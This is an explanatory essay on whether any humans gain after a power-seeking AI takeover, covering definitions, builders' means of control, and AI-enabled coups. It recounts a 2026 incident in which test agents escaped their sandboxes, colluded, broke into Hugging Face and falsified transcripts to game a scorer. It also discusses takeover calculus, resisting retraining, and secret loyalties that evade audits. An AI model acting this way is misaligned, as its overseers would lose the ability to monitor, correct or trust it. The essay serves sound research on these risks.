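# Whether humans keep any advantage after a power-seeking AI takes control

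## What counts as an AI taking control, and what could a human gain from it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, acting against the intentions of the people who made them, gain effectively all the power that humans and human institutions hold today. Most writing on the subject treats a takeover as a danger to humanity as a whole. Writers less often ask whether particular humans would gain from one, such as the company that built the system, the government that backed it, a person who thought the system was loyal, the people who helped it, or the owners of land and shares. Because no takeover has happened, answers rest mainly on argument, analogy and openly stated guesses. Some disagreements that seem to be about the future are actually about what words mean.

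### Misalignment, power and superintelligence

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse, which is different from being bad at its job. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an AI designed to make money on the stock market. If the AI loses money because it wrongly expects a share to rise, its behaviour is unintended, but it had the right goal and failed through lack of competence. The report compares misaligned behaviour, which is unintended but competent, to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

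A misaligned AI does not necessarily threaten anyone's hold on power. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might supply only one of two towns during storms because of a flaw in its goals. This would cause harm, but the AI would not be stopping engineers from correcting it. Power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep influence, resources or freedom from correction, is a greater worry. Power here means anything, such as money, computing capacity or control of factories, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Almost by definition, an agent will usually do better with more power, whatever its goals. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence.

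OpenAI saw a toy version of this when it trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, not for controlling blocks or ramps. The hiders learned to shut themselves in a room with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. This is a small result because, as Carlsmith notes, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and the trainers were not trying to discourage them from grabbing resources.

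A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Carlsmith's later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, makes an exception for tasks like tic-tac-toe, where it is impossible to be much better than a competent human. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. A superintelligence on an isolated computer, or among others of equal ability, may not have one. Humans could lose their position even if no AI has a decisive advantage. No single person or government rules the world, yet humans collectively decide what happens to chimpanzees. Carlsmith uses this comparison to challenge the comforting idea that AIs would keep one another in check, since they might do so and still leave humans with no say in what happens.

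### The argument from power-seeking to catastrophe

Carlsmith's 2021 report sets out the worry in six steps, each conditional on those before it. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over humans would affect those plans. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, building them so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Sixth, this is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures still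 open to civilisation. Carlsmith gave the first step a probability of 65% and the second 80%, and put the whole chain at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised that last figure to more than 10%. He described the estimate as subjective and highly unstable, and it is best read as one careful person's opinion.

The step from seeking power to holding it matters most for the question of who gains. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* holds that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will. This is hard to dispute, because "capable" already implies that an attempt would succeed. Carlsmith is more cautious and does not think success is certain, because an AI seeking power would need secrecy, computing capacity, money and probably human labour, and would face defenders with their own AI tools.

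In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales finds that most of the literature tries to show that AIs could gain vast power, then assumes that humans would lose theirs. He grants for the sake of argument that AIs could gain such power, and concludes that it could disempower humans in several ways, but that the most radical ways require extremely strong AI power, for which the case is still speculative. He guesses that AIs will not seek power insatiably.

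### Three ways for power to move

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) defines takeover strictly, as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. AIs count as misaligned if they end up going egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other human group controls them. The definition excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, if the AIs largely uphold those deals. It also excludes outcomes in which emulated human minds, running on computers, hold an appreciable share of the power.

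The clauses exclude a general who conquers the world with an army of obedient AIs, and AIs that buy the world at a fair price and pay in full. They include an AI that promises half the world's governments protection, takes their armies and then ignores the promise. A less clear case is an AI that bribes a few officials, pays them all in full and takes everything else by force. The natural reading is that this still counts, since the honest deals account for only a small part of the power it gained.

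An AI takeover differs from two related outcomes. In a human takeover, a person or small group seizes power using AIs that obey them. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AIs replace them in the economy, the state and culture, without any person or AI seizing power. Writers on risk use various terms to distinguish takeover from gradual disempowerment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists several, including "active" and "passive" loss of control (AIs undermine oversight, or people stop exercising it) and "decisive" and "accumulative" loss of control (a quick and overt takeover, or a slow build-up to a breaking point).

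| | Who decides afterwards | How power moved | What ordinary people still have | What former leaders still have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AIs that no human group directs | AIs seized it | Whatever the AIs leave or give them | The same, unless the AIs treat them differently |
| Human takeover | One person or a small group, through obedient AIs | The group seized it | Whatever the new rulers allow | Nothing secure, unless they belong to the group |
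| Gradual disempowerment | AIs and AI-run institutions, perhaps with nobody in charge | Humans handed over tasks and decisions piece by piece | Formal rights and property, with less and less effect | Titles and offices, with less and less behind them |

A case in one row can turn into a case in another. In Carlsmith's example, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army. If the dictator wants a neighbouring country invaded and the AI invades it, the AI has done what the dictator intended, however bad the result. If it then refuses to hand the army back, it has "gone rogue", Carlsmith's term for an AI that seeks power in ways neither its user nor its designer intended. The attempted human takeover has then become the start of an AI takeover, and the dictator is in much the same position as everyone else. A slow handover can also end in an AI takeover, because an AI that already does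 a laboratory's security work can sabotage it more easily, and one that already runs the police can coerce people more easily.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans toward the view that ordinary people would fare worse if a human seized control than if an AI did. People who would seize the world are unlikely to be average, and humans are capable of revenge and sadism, which Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. However, an AI takeover would mean that the attempt to give the AI acceptable goals had at least partly failed, and its values could be far stranger than any human's. Davidson presents the argument as a rough research note with low confidence, and it rests partly on extrapolation from how pleasantly chatbots behaved in early 2025. It is still a reason not to assume that human rule would be better for the people it excludes from power.

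### Control, relative gain and absolute gain

A person could keep or gain three different things in any of these outcomes. One is control over what happens. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that it always depends on who has it and at what level. For example, someone may fully control what they eat for dinner without having any control over the law. Takeover concerns high-level control, meaning influence over the decisions that shape a society, including the decision to stop or correct the AIs. A parliament has this kind of control if it can order an AI-run power grid to shut down and the grid shuts down.

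Relative gain means being better off than other people or states, even if everyone is worse off than before. Suppose AIs take over two rival countries, and only one keeps its electricity and hospitals running. Its citizens have gained relative to their rivals, though they no longer govern anything and may be poorer than they were a year earlier.

Absolute gain means being better off, in length of life, comfort or wealth, than one would have been without the takeover. A retired teacher gains in this sense if an AI-run hospital cures a cancer that would otherwise have been fatal, even if humans never again vote on anything that matters. A cure that AIs under human control would also have produced doesn't count as a gain, even though it leaves the teacher better off than before the takeover.

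Bales calls humans disenfranchised when they lose influence over the shape of civilisation, and incapacitated when they lose the means to build a good life for themselves, including food, shelter, friendships and meaningful activity. A comfortable population with no say in anything is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. His remaining category, domination, covers illegitimate power over people. He distinguishes the ability to control people from the active use of that ability, so AIs might be able to coerce every human alive without ever doing it.

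### How much the definition settles

By Greenblatt's definition, no human keeps control after an AI takeover. If a lab, dictator or parliament still held a substantial share of power, the event would not count as a takeover. Since the claim that nobody keeps control is true by definition, a lab director could accept it and still believe that the lab's own bid for power would turn out differently.

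The definition leaves open which outcome a given attempt would produce. Someone who builds a powerful AI hoping to rule through it may get a human takeover or an AI takeover. The attempt may also fail, or end in some division of power. Carlsmith briefly considers power-sharing. Humans might settle for it if they were unable to dislodge a misaligned AI, for instance because it had made too many copies of itself, or were unwilling to accept what removing it would require. He doubts that such a settlement would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals that has already grabbed power would have reason and continuing opportunity to grab more. The definition also leaves open what people without power would receive.

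Suppose a society grants AIs legal rights. The AIs work, save, invest and stand for office, and over some decades they come to own nearly everything and write most of the laws. They break no laws and deceive nobody. Their goals are strange by human standards, but humans live long and pleasant lives alongside them. Whether this counts as a takeover can depend heavily on the wording of the definition.

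If "takeover" means any outcome in which AIs hold most of the power, the AIs have taken over, though in a fairly agreeable way. Greenblatt's definition suggests they have not, to the extent that they gained their power by trade and kept their side of it. Carlsmith also answers no in the later essay, where a voluntary transfer of power to AIs is not a "loss of control" provided that nobody manipulated or coerced the humans and no AI went rogue. An earlier version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* set the aim as avoiding a takeover flagrantly contrary to human intentions and interests. Under that wording the answer is less clear, because people may consent to every step without having intended the overall result. For Bales, the humans are disenfranchised in any case.

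A further test is whether humans could reverse the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Depending on AIs or temporarily delegating to them is not enough. Humans in the lawful society might or might not be permanently disempowered, depending on whether their votes and property could still change anything against the wishes of the AI majority.

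*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss and could be good, because humans are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might increase their effective control over events. This argument is persuasive when the AIs share human aims, but it doesn't apply to AIs with strange goals of their own, which may behave well only while doing so serves those goals.

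The inhabitants of the lawful society have the same houses, incomes and doctors whichever word applies. But the definitions do reflect how the AIs behaved while gaining power, which is of some use to a human who hopes to keep what the AIs provide. If the AIs honoured their agreements while humans could still punish a breach, that is some evidence that they will keep honouring them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a patient AI with worse intentions would have behaved the same way.

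## Could the lab or state that built the AI keep control of it?

A builder has by definition lost control after an AI takeover, but it might be able to prevent one. A laboratory starts with means of control that nobody else has, and a state that backs it also has police and an army. If enough of these still worked against an AI trying to seize power, the attempt would fail, and the builder might even end up stronger. The evidence is mostly argument, plus one well-documented incident from July 2026.

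### What the builder holds

Legal ownership gives a laboratory control of an AI only while institutions can enforce it. A laboratory that owns a model can sue a thief, and a court can order a data-centre company to hand over a machine. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But courts normally discipline people by taking away their money or liberty, and an AI legally has neither. Courts therefore have to rely on the people and companies around the AI to carry out their orders, and those orders fail once these people and companies can't comply or depend on the AI so heavily that they won't.

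Holding the model's files gives the builder a more direct form of control. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. The builder can restrict access to the weights or delete them, but deletion only helps if no copy exists elsewhere. The builder also can't learn what the AI wants just by having the files. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers reward an AI for what it does but largely don't know why it does it, and that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

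An engineer who notices that a model cheats can retrain it with penalties for cheating. The penalties may change its goals, or only how it behaves when it expects someone to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Retraining also requires that the AI not interfere with the process, and an AI that wants to protect its goals has a reason to interfere.

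A lab or state can switch the AI off without understanding its goals, but it must know which machines the AI runs on, have people there who will follow the instruction, and accept the disruption. The disruption grows as the AI does more. A laboratory that stops an experiment may lose a few days of work, but a government that has put an AI in charge of payments, hospital supplies and air defence would have to do without all three, possibly during the crisis that made it want to switch the AI off.

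Police and soldiers can guard a data centre, arrest a person or destroy a building. Only the state has them, so a laboratory losing control of its AI would first have to convince officials that the danger was real. The state also needs its chain of command to obey. If an army has replaced many of its people with AI-run systems, the AI it is trying to stop might control its weapons, or one person might if someone has built in a secret loyalty. And soldiers cannot easily reach a data centre in another country, particularly if that country has nuclear weapons.

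Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that humans could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence. Whatever its goals, it would have a strong reason to prevent this, and it could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running. They compare humans controlling it to small children controlling an adult. The comparison is reasonable for a very large gap in ability, but a child with the only key to a locked room does control the adult inside, at least until the adult persuades the child to open the door. Similarly, an AI cleverer than its makers might remain under control for some time if it had little access to machines or people. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a determined superintelligence would come before it reached that level. If they are right, the builder's means of control would help only if the builder noticed the problem early.

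### How early would a builder notice?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including one built only for internal research. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and intended to keep them off the internet and away from one another. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

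The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators came from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent six days at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traces the behaviour back to training runs in May.

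| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a file | No known response |
| Late May | Some reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions | An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and internet access |
| 4–8 July | Their heavy activity brought down the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to clear the messages, and resumed its tests |
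| 8–12 July | They set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 13–19 July | They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate |

Hugging Face made the attack public three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

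Some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. So a builder can restart the system that is causing the trouble even when some of its staff know the relevant facts.

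Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained illegitimately. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI hadn't included a transcript check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

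Some agents recognised that their actions were probably not allowed. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A single agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, roughly a tenth of all those on the board. This matters to a builder who relies on instructions, because the agents understood theirs but gave more weight to passing the test and to one another's requests.

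The agents also did extensive research into altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries. The falsifications were small, but a company that wants to know what thousands of agents are doing has to rely on such records, and often on other AIs to read them. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on both, and they warn that the AI agents they used for the analysis were often unreliable and that their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

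OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. In the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators suggests that there might not be another such warning, but this is a personal opinion that a single incident cannot support.

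No agent gained lasting power. OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. Shutting the agents down worked once people understood it was necessary, even though the agents had by then gained administrator access to part of the company's network. The agents were also a poor model of a unified opponent, since they got in one another's way and some ignored requests to pause. Most importantly, they were trying to pass a test, and neither investigation describes a plan to rule anyone. The incident is fairly strong evidence that a leading laboratory can be slow to understand what its own systems are doing, but much weaker evidence about whether it could stop an AI that had planned for being discovered.

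### Do clever agents usually ruin the people who employ them?

Economics offers a more optimistic view. Economists have long studied cases where one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal can't see. An agency rent is what the agent gains from this beyond the pay needed to cover the work.

For example, suppose a firm's owner hires a manager for a project that brings in £100,000 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 80% if the manager works hard and 40% if he doesn't, and working hard costs him the equivalent of £10,000. The owner sees only the result, and she can't fine him for a failure that may be bad luck. A bonus of £25,000 for success is just enough to make hard work worthwhile, because it raises his expected bonus from £10,000 to £20,000. After subtracting the cost of the work, he is £10,000 ahead on average,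 which is his rent. The owner expects to keep £60,000, compared with £40,000 if she offered no bonus and he didn't work hard. She loses something because she can't watch him, but hiring him and paying the bonus is still well worth it.

The economist Robin Hanson relied on results of this sort in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AIs pursue easily measured targets such as profit, some of them come to seek influence, and humans slowly lose the ability to steer society. Hanson found it plausible that AIs' rents would grow as AIs did more, but only roughly in proportion to the value they produced, so humans would lose more through bad agents but also gain more through useful ones. He pointed out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet still tend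 to find modest rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable ones.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Stuart Armstrong mentions child monarchs who fared very badly, including Edward V of England, whose protector deposed him and probably had him killed, and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong objects that Hanson drew on economic life, where courts and rivals punish an agent who goes too far. In politics, many agents have escaped punishment by taking over whatever could have punished them.

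A reader of Armstrong's essay objected that he had picked out the failures. The objection is fair, and a more useful test would compare how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult rulers. If the rates were similar, a large gap in ability might not matter much. Armstrong's cases show that a principal can lose everything, a possibility the usual economic models leave out, but they don't show that capable agents usually turn on their principals.

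Suppose the manager in the example can now steal assets worth £200,000 as well as shirk. If he is caught, he loses the assets and goes to prison, which he would pay £100,000 to avoid. Honest work leaves him £10,000 better off, so theft is worth trying only if the chance of getting caught is below about 63%. Above that level, the owner can keep the same contract and expect the same profit. If the manager also commands the police, the chance of getting caught is close to zero, and the owner can keep him honest only by giving him about as much as he could steal.

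Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined whether the economists' models apply to such a case. They searched the literature, consulted specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which the principal accidentally rewards a catastrophic action she hadn't thought of. Economists have had little reason to study this result because it follows so directly from the assumptions. The modest rents that agents receive in the literature are therefore not good evidence that an AI couldn't overthrow its builder, nor are they evidence that it would.

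Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not need unusually high rents, because AIs could grow rich on ordinary ones. Humans would probably be richer in absolute terms than without AI, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future, and a later conflict could leave them worse off overall. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who does the job, then uses the pay to buy a gun and shoot the principal. An economist who measured only the rent would see a normal working relationship. Similarly, a laboratory might earn good profits from an AI for years without learning much about whether the laboratory would keep control of it.

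Carlier and Davidson respond to part of this worry by arguing that if humans couldn't enforce their agreements with AIs, people would promptly realise it and stop using the AIs. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against "promptly", since OpenAI resumed testing about six weeks after some of its staff had seen the first signs. A patient AI wouldn't break its agreements early, so people would have no early breach to notice. Some users might also notice the problem but keep using the AI because it was still making them money.

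Hanson's own list of things that make agents hard to manage includes hidden information and easy coordination among agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes AIs that secretly pursue their own goals in similar terms, and recommends the tools economists have developed for such conflicts. Competition among agents would normally help the principal, and Carlier and Davidson note that AIs are easy to copy, so a builder could make many of them compete and keep their rents low. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which the company had intended to work separately, pooled their efforts within days of finding one another. Hanson's argument gives a lab good reason to expect profits while it can still replace or punish its AIs, but little reason to expect that this ability will last.

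### Could an AI gain power without the builder losing any?

Bales offers a different reason for hope by distinguishing the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer gains money and influence, and patients gain health and can do more, without anyone having to lose. By contrast, a person is worse off when someone else has illegitimate power over them. Instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power, concerns the power to do things. Bales concludes that AIs gaining power does not by itself imply that humans will lose it.

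The argument is sound, but it helps the builder less than it helps most people. A farmer's power to grow food may be unaffected when an AI learns to design better chips. The builder, however, wants to keep power over the AI itself, including the ability to correct it and switch it off. If the AI gains freedom from correction, the builder loses that power, even if the builder also becomes richer.

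Bales gives two reasons why an AI might want power over humans: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. The builder is an obvious target for an AI trying to prevent interference, because it knows the system best and has the most direct means of changing it. How far an AI would go might depend on its goals. An AI that only has to advise on one share trade within the next minute has little use for control over its makers, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, might treat even a small risk of interference as worth removing.

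Bales adds that this route to human disempowerment requires the AI's abilities to fall in a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI couldn't gain power over humans, and a very strong one might not bother, since it would have nothing to fear from them and could do the work better itself. Such indifference may protect people from being put to work or closely policed, but it wouldn't give the builder back control of an AI it can no longer affect. Bales also acknowledges that an AI with very large ambitions might take the resources people need without wanting power over anyone.

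Even in the middle range, an AI might prefer trade to force. War would use up resources, and humans under attack could retaliate with the help of other AIs. Bales compares this to countries that trade for one another's goods because conquest would be too expensive. He also imagines AIs that use most of the galaxy's resources but leave the Earth to humans, perhaps because human weapons make taking it too risky. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal would have a better chance of such a settlement than a private lab, if the AI could not disable or take control of the weapons. But the state would then be like a small country with a dangerous neighbour, still governing its territory but no longer directing the AI.

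Bales's doubts about extreme AI power are a reason to question whether a builder would face an AI that powerful, but they do little to show that the builder would win if it did.

### When a takeover attempt would be risky

An AI that wants more power may still decide not to try for it. Carlsmith later set out a framework for when a takeover attempt would be rational for the AI. The AI needs the planning ability and strategic understanding that his six-step argument assumes, and it also has to care about results over a long enough period. If an AI has five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee and can't take over the world in that time, a takeover is of no use to it.

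Its decision then depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how good success would be, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to the necessary methods, and how satisfied it would be if it never tried. These can be combined in a simplified formula. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value of success to the AI, *F* the value of failure, *C* the cost of doing things it objects to, and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. An attempt is worthwhile if

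*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *B*.

If success is worth 100, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 80, an AI with no objections to the methods should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it dislikes lying or violence enough for *C* to be 15, the threshold is 95%. But when success is almost certain, the risk of failure hardly affects the choice, and the AI needs only a modest preference for ruling. Carlsmith thinks many classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on this last case, in which an AI can take over easily and by many different routes.

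The number of ways an AI could take control matters because training may make it object to some methods and not others. If many would work, it can choose one it doesn't object to. If only a few would work, and all of them involve deceiving or harming humans, even fairly imprecise training might be enough to deter it.

The builder has some bargaining power while an attempt remains risky. It can improve security, which lowers *p*, or treat the AI well, which raises *B*. For example, it might promise to preserve an old model's files or leave it some computing power for its own purposes. But the AI has to believe the promise. A builder that can retrain its AI at will can also break its promises, and by then the AI may no longer have the goals that would make it object.

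The prospect of retraining can therefore give an AI a reason to attempt a takeover. Suppose the AI in the example learns that its builder will soon replace its goals. Judged by its current goals, the value of the peaceful alternative might fall from 80 to 10, and an attempt with an 11% chance of success would become worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. The builder can reduce this danger by giving up some of its power to correct the AI, but that power is a large part of the control it wants to keep.

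Carlsmith hopes that humans can use this period to have AIs that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful help make later ones safer. He is more optimistic about preventing any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing AIs with different values from cooperating to take over. OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of a few models and shared an interest in fooling the scorer, so their behavior doesn't show how well AIs with conflicting aims would cooperate. It does suggest that a builder shouldn't count on separate tasks and machines to keep AIs from cooperating.

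### How long would an AI need people to run factories and power plants?

An AI considering a takeover would also have to consider how to keep running afterwards, because its chips wear out and the buildings that house them need electricity, cooling and repairs. If it drove away the people who do this work before machines could replace them, it would eventually stop running. Even an AI far better than humans at research and persuasion could be in this position, because those abilities do not by themselves provide mines, chip factories or repair crews.

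How long the AI would depend on humans is largely guesswork. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the experts gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AIs outperforming humans at most tasks. If progress did speed up that much, the dependence might be short. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production, which suggests it would last longer. The survey also asked about technology in general, so it is a poor guide to when power plants could be fully automated. To end the dependence, the whole supply chain would have to be automated. An AI with robots to run its data centres would still depend on humans if only humans could make replacement chips.

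The builder may not control the part of the supply chain that the AI depends on. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so neither an American laboratory nor the Chinese government could cut off that supply with an order at home. Competition between states makes this harder, because a government that wanted to deny an AI chips or electricity might need help from a rival still using the same AI.

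An AI could also need human workers without needing the lab or state that built it. Bales points out that an AI could pay people to work for it. The staff of a power plant might not know who was paying them, and would have good reasons to keep working even if they did, since their own homes and hospitals use the same electricity. To use the AI's dependence against it, the builder would have to persuade many people to stop work together and accept serious harm to themselves. Similarly, a military junta depends on farmers and railway workers. They can sometimes bring it down with a general strike, but until they do, its dependence on them is of little use to the president it overthrew.

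## Could one person seize power through an AI and stay in charge?

A junta depends on its own soldiers even more than on farmers and railway workers. The soldiers have to obey orders that many of them know are illegal, and each has to expect enough others to obey too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence and let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. This would be a human takeover as long as the AIs kept obeying.

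### Why a coup has always needed other people

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer ordered to arrest the parliament expects the coup to fail, so he refuses, which makes it more likely to fail. A dictator in office also needs people to collect taxes, run ministries and guard prisons, and any of them can refuse, warn others or work slowly.

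If robots replaced the soldiers and AI systems replaced the officials, a leader would need obedience only from the machines. He wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Strikes would lose much of their force if AIs could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped him, so they would have less protection than past dictators' allies, who remained useful.

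The argument concerns AIs that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Such AIs would be far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared. Forethought names three developments that would make a coup using them more likely.

One person could seize power through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to whoever heads an institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because people will press for AIs that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that military AIs obey him. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, an army hurrying to match a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when he gives an illegal order.

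Another way to seize power through an AI is to give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. The head of an AI company is probably in the best position to do this. He could tell the AIs that do the company's research to build the loyalty into the next generation, and each generation could pass it on until the army bought a system that had it. The army might inspect the system carefully, but by then the system could be trying hard to pass the inspection.

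*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor can question a model but can't look inside it. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes one such experiment by Lamerton and Roger and notes that the loyalties were narrow. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper by Kwon and colleagues classifies a loyalty by how wide a range of situations triggers it and how freely the model then chooses what to do. A model that gives one planted answer to one planted phrase is narrow in both respects. A coup would probably need a much broader loyalty, because the system would have to recognise when to act and use its own judgement for weeks.

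In the best-known case involving a commercial product, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found in July 2025 that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. Forethought defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody creates on purpose and doesn't disclose, so Grok didn't have one if xAI's account is true. But the case suggests that a model can come to favour one person without anybody planning it.

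The remaining development is exclusive access, where a few people can use far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs or a government merger could leave only one or two leading projects. Inside a project, executives could replace researchers with AIs and then have no reason to share the best systems with anyone. A person in this position would have sole control of AIs that could do the work of an enormous staff of strategists, lawyers and hackers. Even if the army were still human, these AIs could help that person, for example, to win elections or convince officers that a coup had already succeeded.

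A person with this much power could still lose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power does not by itself show that disempowerment would be permanent, and that anyone predicting this has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AIs would have replaced the people who could have corrected the situation. This is convincing for a fully automated state, but much less so for one where most soldiers and officials are still human. Forethought also thinks early precautions could make the risk very low. It recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers and ensuring that no single person commands enough of it for a coup. A determined leader might get rid of such rules, but many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work to remove the rules first.

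### How would the leader know that the AI was loyal?

A leader who seizes power through an AI could lose that power if he is wrong about the AI's loyalty. Forethought considers the possibility that people who had unknowingly failed to align their AIs might use them in a coup, which might succeed for a time, until the AIs seized power themselves. Few people would attempt a coup with an obviously disloyal AI, so the danger to a leader comes from one that behaves perfectly until he has won.

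A general learns little about his AI's loyalty from its good behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he thinks the AI is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal. A loyal AI always acts loyal, while a disloyal one has a 90% chance of acting loyal until it is secure, because it has little to gain from showing its intentions early. Out of 200 such AIs, all 100 loyal ones and 90 of the 100 disloyal ones would behave well. After watching his AI carry out every order, the general can therefore be about 53% confident that it is loyal (100 out of 190), up from 50%.

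His confidence depends on what he believed at the start and on how well a disloyal AI can hide:

| Chance that a disloyal AI acts loyal | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% | Confidence afterwards, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 91% | 98% |

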